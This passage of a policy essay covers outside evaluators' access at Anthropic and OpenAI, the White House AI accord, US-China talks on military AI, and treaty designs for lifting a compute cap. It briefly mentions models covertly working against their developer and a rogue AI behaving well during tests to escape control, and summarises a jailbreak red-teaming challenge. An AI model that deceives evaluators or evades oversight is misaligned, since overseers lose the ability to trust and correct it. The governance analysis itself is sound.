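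Publication rights were the hardest issue. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms under which the company reviewed and approved what assessors published. Amodei promised in September 2026 that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control on 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters, cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

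Anthropic announced terms for METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares three of the arrangements, using details from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

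| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it |
| Access | Six people with company hardware, offices and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Enough for a narrow review | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
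| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Most other material | Material outside the agreed assessment |
| Publication | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic must approve | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge in METR's case. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed, which makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a bad result by redacting it. But Anthropic chose its evaluators, and the first one it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that it already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from evaluators, who wrote that embedded evaluators should have no other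 significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI has kept its pledge only in part. Mowshowitz praises its choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. An important restriction is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

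Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If OpenAI's staff believe him, evaluators will learn less from them, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

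The terms for METR and Apollo cover what they may see and publish, but not what the company must do if they find a serious danger, so access alone does not make them certifiers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. One of the accord's four safety measures is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

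The accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". It does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company can satisfy it with a narrow review or a broad one. OpenAI considers its November agreements to fulfill the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though he thinks the agreements break Altman's earlier promise.

The accord puts off the question of binding rules and sets no condition for reopening it. It could have set a date for Congress to consider legislation, or specified an audit result that would lead Congress to do so. Trump instead praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Supporters of the accord can say that it got competing companies to accept outside review within weeks, which a law could not have done. But the accord includes no penalty for a company that ignores it.

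### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that, according to the White House, the governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

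Such a channel could help in a crisis, for example if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers and the first country's government wanted to explain that it had not ordered the attack. But the channel does not limit either country's AI programme, so it is not an interim measure that could lead to a larger decision.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, China's news agency, reported a more general statement by Xi. Rediff (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

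Bessent's first phrase covers every military decision an AI system makes, including small ones such as how a drone avoids an obstacle. His second covers only major actions, as does his later statement in the interview that no major operation should start without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which actions count as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

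Monitoring would be difficult because an inspector would need to see how commands pass through a rival's military systems, and that information would be extremely useful to an attacker. The promise could also lose its meaning without anyone breaking it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation in two seconds still takes part in the decision but has little control over it.

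The understanding does not limit AI development. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). He did not say when or under what conditions such rules would take effect.

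### Why neither country wants to slow down

American officials have given several reasons. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent argues that American companies must stay at the frontier because their models are the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, objects to international control itself and wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

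Bessent's argument is the strongest of these, because a country that stops improving its defences while attackers improve their tools becomes less safe. But it is an argument against a pause by the United States alone. A verified pause by both countries would also slow improvements in attackers' tools, though it would not affect models that anyone can already download.

China's objection is about its right to catch up. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposed technological monopolies and barriers that obstruct other countries. The initiative does not rule out safety limits, but it gives China grounds to reject any that would keep it behind.

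The two positions conflict over what kind of limit would be fair. Suppose Trump is right that China is 12 months behind. If both countries stopped training for six months, China would still be 12 months behind. If both accepted a ceiling at the current American level, China could reach it within a year and the American lead would disappear. The United States therefore has more reason to object to a ceiling than to a halt, and the reverse is true for China.

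American export controls add to the difficulty. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China can therefore object that the United States is already slowing Chinese development while refusing to slow its own.

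## Designing the later decision in an AI agreement

Before a government accepts a cap on AI training, it will want to know under what conditions the cap would be raised. Drafts such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* focused more on the restrictions than on how they would end, which is the subject of Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke's central term is "relaxation condition", meaning a condition that, once met, loosens a limit on AI development. The compute cap would rise in steps until it was so high that the agreement had in effect ended.

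Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China. Some states outside it can develop frontier AI, no signatory can switch off another's chips, and the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. Finke assumes that the signatories take the risk from AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. The American government takes it much less seriously. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The scheme could help governments that already want a limit but gives others little reason to want one.

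### How earlier treaties end

Finke searched weapons and environmental treaties for a clause ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose, and found none. Their exit clauses mostly cover parties that want to leave before that point.

| Treaty | Term | Notice a party must give to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a party gives notice | 2 years | Japan |
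| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | 3 months | North Korea, though many states do not recognise this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) on the ozone layer | No end date, but no exit in the first 4 years | 1 year | Nobody |
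| START (1991) | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date, but no exit in the first 3 years | 1 year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 1 year | Nobody |

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six months Finke gives. Most of the weapons treaties allow a party to leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the party judges this for itself. Negotiators of an AI agreement can copy these clauses, but they have no model for a clause that ends a limit because the limit has succeeded.

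### Four criteria for a relaxation condition

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies work hard to satisfy it for profit and opponents of AI work hard to prevent that
- verifiability: whether all signatories can tell that someone has met the condition, from evidence they trust
- sovereignty: whether a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI
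- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Governments that expect large economic gains from AI will want the limit loosened as soon as that is safe, so they need an accurate condition for loosening it. If they also fear AI, they will tolerate some intrusion and novelty, as they did when they accepted nuclear inspectors.

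Finke's grades for seven types of condition are:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
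| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

If a treaty had no condition and no exit clause, a party could normally leave only with the consent of all the others, so the limit might outlast the danger. Finke's text rates the precedent for this option as low rather than medium. A fixed end date is easy to check but unrelated to the risk, and companies that expected the limit to lapse would spend the final months preparing to train.

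Counting incidents looks more promising. Finke cites a repository that listed 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of which it attributed to malicious actors. But anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident, and safe use of existing systems is weak evidence about more powerful ones. A global AI project would reduce the race between companies, but if the condition required a particular state to join, that state could keep the limit in force by staying out.

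Finke uses "preparedness" to mean progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI. A council of experts might estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might hesitate to bind themselves to such a judgement, since they could weigh unemployment or misuse differently from the council. The agreement could instead list research problems to solve, such as proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or explaining all its outputs in terms people can understand. Finke recommends none of these in particular and considers none sufficient alone.

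Parties could dispute what even a narrow test shows. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which Finke cites, describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten questions. They often succeeded on some questions, but nobody succeeded on all ten. If full successes occurred at a constant rate of one per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, so the result cannot rule out that rate. A million hours of similar attacks might then produce 1,000 successes. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten questions within five days. A relaxation condition based on such a test would have to specify who does the testing, for how long, and what happens if someone breaks the system after it has passed.

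The choice of condition also depends on how Finke ranks the criteria. Suppose a high grade earns 2 points, a medium grade 1 and a low grade 0, and the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Progress in preparedness then comes first with 13 points, and the absence of incidents second with 11. If verifiability moves to the top and the rest keep their order, the absence of incidents wins by 13 to 12. There is a good case for ranking verifiability higher, because Iran received sanctions relief in January 2016 on the same day the IAEA reported that it had completed the steps on a checklist, whereas officials in Kosovo could always find a standard that the province had not fully met.

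### Finke's recommendation

Because nobody can yet write an accurate condition, Finke proposes that the parties limit AI now and write the condition later:

1. A compute cap applies from the start and lasts five years.
2. During those years the parties set up an organisation, which proposes relaxation conditions. These must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. The parties decide whether to accept the proposed conditions.
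4. If they cannot agree after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.
5. A party can leave at any time because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

The parties would therefore defer two decisions. Within five or seven years, they would choose the conditions for raising the cap, and the cap would rise only after the organisation found that those conditions had been met.

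The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They set binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. Two years of research without limits did little harm to the ozone layer, but if AI efficiency keeps tripling each year, the computation needed for a dangerous system would fall to a ninth in that time. The organisation would also learn from an early cap how safety research fares under restrictions, which would help it write realistic conditions.

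The four months come from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the level of the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to train again before that state finishes building. Finke assumes that the run would need roughly one large American data centre, and cites Epoch AI figures showing that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but that a company has completed one frontier facility in about 4. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

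A four-month notice period would protect signatories from outsiders better than from each other. A signatory that gave notice could switch chips already serving customers to training on the day its obligations ended. With 100,000 H100s, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The other signatories could use the notice period to persuade it to stay or to prepare their own training runs. A lower cap would also weaken the case for four months, because an outsider could exceed it with a smaller data centre, which would take less time to build.

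### Who would certify, and who gives what first

The new organisation would both draft the conditions and certify whether they had been met. This would help because the people who write a test know how to administer it. But Finke does not specify who would appoint the staff or whether they could enter company laboratories. If the organisation had to rely on what companies chose to show it, it would have the same difficulty as the evaluators inside OpenAI, who cannot publish what employees tell them unless they can confirm it.

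All the parties have to approve the conditions, which prevents the organisation from imposing tests that are too lax or too strict but also makes agreement difficult. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 signatories. If each were 98 per cent likely to accept a proposal, and they decided independently, the chance that all would accept would be 0.98^33, or about 51 per cent. Finke suggests that the agreement could instead name a smaller group whose consent would be enough. The United States and China would surely belong to it, so either could still block any proposal.

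Evidence would be easier to judge if the organisation divided each of Finke's three subjects into separate findings. For misuse, it could set how many hours outside testers spend attacking a model at a defined capability level. For effects on society, Finke suggests that each government submit a plan in a specified format. An inspector can verify that the plan exists, but this shows little about whether the plan would work. Rogue AI is the hardest subject, because a system that intends to escape human control has a reason to behave well during tests.

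All signatories would accept the cap at the same time, but they would give up different things. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead that a common ceiling would erase. China would have to open its data centres to inspectors before it knew when the cap would rise. Finke's scheme does not compensate signatories for these losses, but negotiators could add terms that do. For example, the United States could relax some chip export controls in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the cap.

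### Three other ways to defer the decision

Scher and colleagues, whose compute cap Finke takes as a starting point, propose an agreement with no end date. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a field of safety research with years of demonstrated success, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project. They leave the details open. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, whose consensus would be needed to weaken the limits. A technical body would test models trained within the limits and advise whether the thresholds were still right. All parties would review the agreement every three years.

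Leaving would be much harder than under Finke's scheme. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could sabotage or bomb the project. The draft presents these terms as a deterrent, but they might also discourage governments from signing.

A second proposal is to build the means of stopping AI development before anyone decides to use them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this an "Off Switch". It consists of the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments that disagree about the danger could still build it, since building it doesn't commit them to using it, and it could also help against terrorists who misuse AI. Barnett and Scher envisage halts ranging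 from an emergency response to a moratorium lasting decades. They list the American government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible controllers, and leave open the question of what should trigger a halt, which they say needs research. They acknowledge that a false alarm could be costly, and that someone might seize the controls to gain power.

The international test-ban network works well, but the treaty it serves is still not in force, which is a warning for an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting, because once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, and that would take more invasive inspections. If governments prepared a halt now but ordered it only after that point, it would be much harder to enforce.

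In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for an immediate ban on developing superintelligence. It says governments should lift the ban only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among the signatories. The newsletter post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' polling, 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent favoured the status quo.

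The statement is the only one of these proposals that makes public consent a separate condition for going ahead. A treaty would have to specify how to measure that consent, such as by a referendum or a legislative vote, and neither would mean the same in China as in the United States. It would also have to define "broad consensus". If 80 per cent of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe and the other 20 per cent expected it to kill everyone, supporters and opponents of the ban could both claim the wording favoured them.

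| Proposal | What applies first | What would change it | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Compute cap | Conditions that a new organisation proposes | The signatories | The cap ends after five years |
| Scher and colleagues | Compute cap, monitoring of chips, limits on research | Progress on safety that the parties have yet to define | United States and China at first, by consensus | The limits continue |
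| Barnett and Scher | No limit, only preparations for a halt | Signs of danger that governments have yet to define | Undecided | Development continues |
| Future of Life Institute | Ban on superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Undecided | The ban continues |

Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might reach their agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and early research on verification. They would then open secure channels, tell each other in confidence where their data centres are, and announce large training runs in advance. They would test ways to verify chip use and negotiate a cap only after these steps. By late 2026 the two countries had taken a few of the early steps. Besides the incident channel, Bessent expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The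 Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help with a later relaxation condition, since the governments would agree on test results more easily if they already used the same tests.

### Whom expiry favours

Under Finke's scheme, a government that wants to train without limits only has to reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension for the cap to lapse. This suits the country with the most chips, because the cap restricts the size of training runs but not the number of chips a country can collect for other work. When the cap ended, that country could put five years of new chips and better algorithms into a single run. Its rivals, and anyone worried about safety, would then face a sudden jump in capability.

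A cap that continued by default would shift the advantage to the side that was content with it. Suppose Arvia has far more chips than Belmar, and each would gain 50 from an agreed set of relaxation conditions. If the cap lapsed, Arvia would gain 60 and Belmar 20, so Arvia would wait for the deadline. If the cap continued, Arvia would gain 35 and Belmar 55, so Belmar would reject every proposal. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by rejecting proposals to relax them.

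Governments that would refuse a permanent limit may sign one that expires after five years, and the approaching deadline would press the more cautious side to accept workable conditions. But expiry fits badly with Finke's own priorities. Finke ranks accuracy first and grades a fixed time limit low on it, yet under this scheme development would restart on a fixed date if the talks failed, whatever the evidence on safety. If the danger is as great as Finke assumes, a mistaken restart might be impossible to undo, which is worse than the two-year delay a mistaken extension would cause.

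A better design would continue the cap by default and include Finke's provision for withdrawal on four months' notice. A government could still resume training, but it would have to announce and justify its withdrawal rather than let the cap expire. This could matter because, in Finke's scenario, the parties keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. The requirement would not stop a government that no longer cared about its reputation.

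### Objections to a deferred AI decision

Critics can object that nobody knows what evidence would show that a powerful AI system is safe, so the parties might be waiting for something that never arrives. Finke answers that the interim period would give them time to find out. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts first, and wants companies to turn their conditions for releasing a model into conditions that would justify loosening a limit. Five years may still be too short. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but that the research could take decades. Some companies hope to speed it up by giving the work to AI systems. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to be safe may not solve the problem, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy. These doubts are a reason to choose a default that does not depend on finishing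 the research in time.

A common ceiling would erode the leading country's advantage rather than lock it in, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead. Other countries could still complain of lock-in, because a council of two governments would control a technology they all need. The draft agreement offers them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but lets the council decide whether they get a seat. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lasting authoritarian control under a halt as medium, the same as if governments left AI companies largely alone and lower than under an American national project. That comparison depends on their forecast being right that superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and concentrate power in very few hands.

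A cap would also delay benefits that more capable systems might bring, such as new medicines. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI under a compute cap. This progress would reduce the delay in benefits, but governments would also have to accept some of the risk that the cap was meant to prevent.

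A temporary limit may become permanent, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Its parties agreed in 1968 to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Under Finke's scheme, this could happen only if the parties agreed to it. In Scher and colleagues' draft, permanence is the default, and a review every three years would not change that if even one council member objected. Finke also warns that some groups may work to keep a limit after AI has become safe. A certifier's public findings would make this harder to defend, but they could not force a government to vote to loosen the limit.

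States outside the agreement are the most serious problem for a five-year period. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Finke's agreement includes more countries, but an outsider could still reach the cap before the organisation had finished its work, and signatories would then start to withdraw. Scher and colleagues would try to prevent this with export controls and sanctions, and with force as a last resort. Export controls are much more credible than force, because so few factories make advanced chips. The parties would promise not to retaliate against each other's strikes, but a state outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons.
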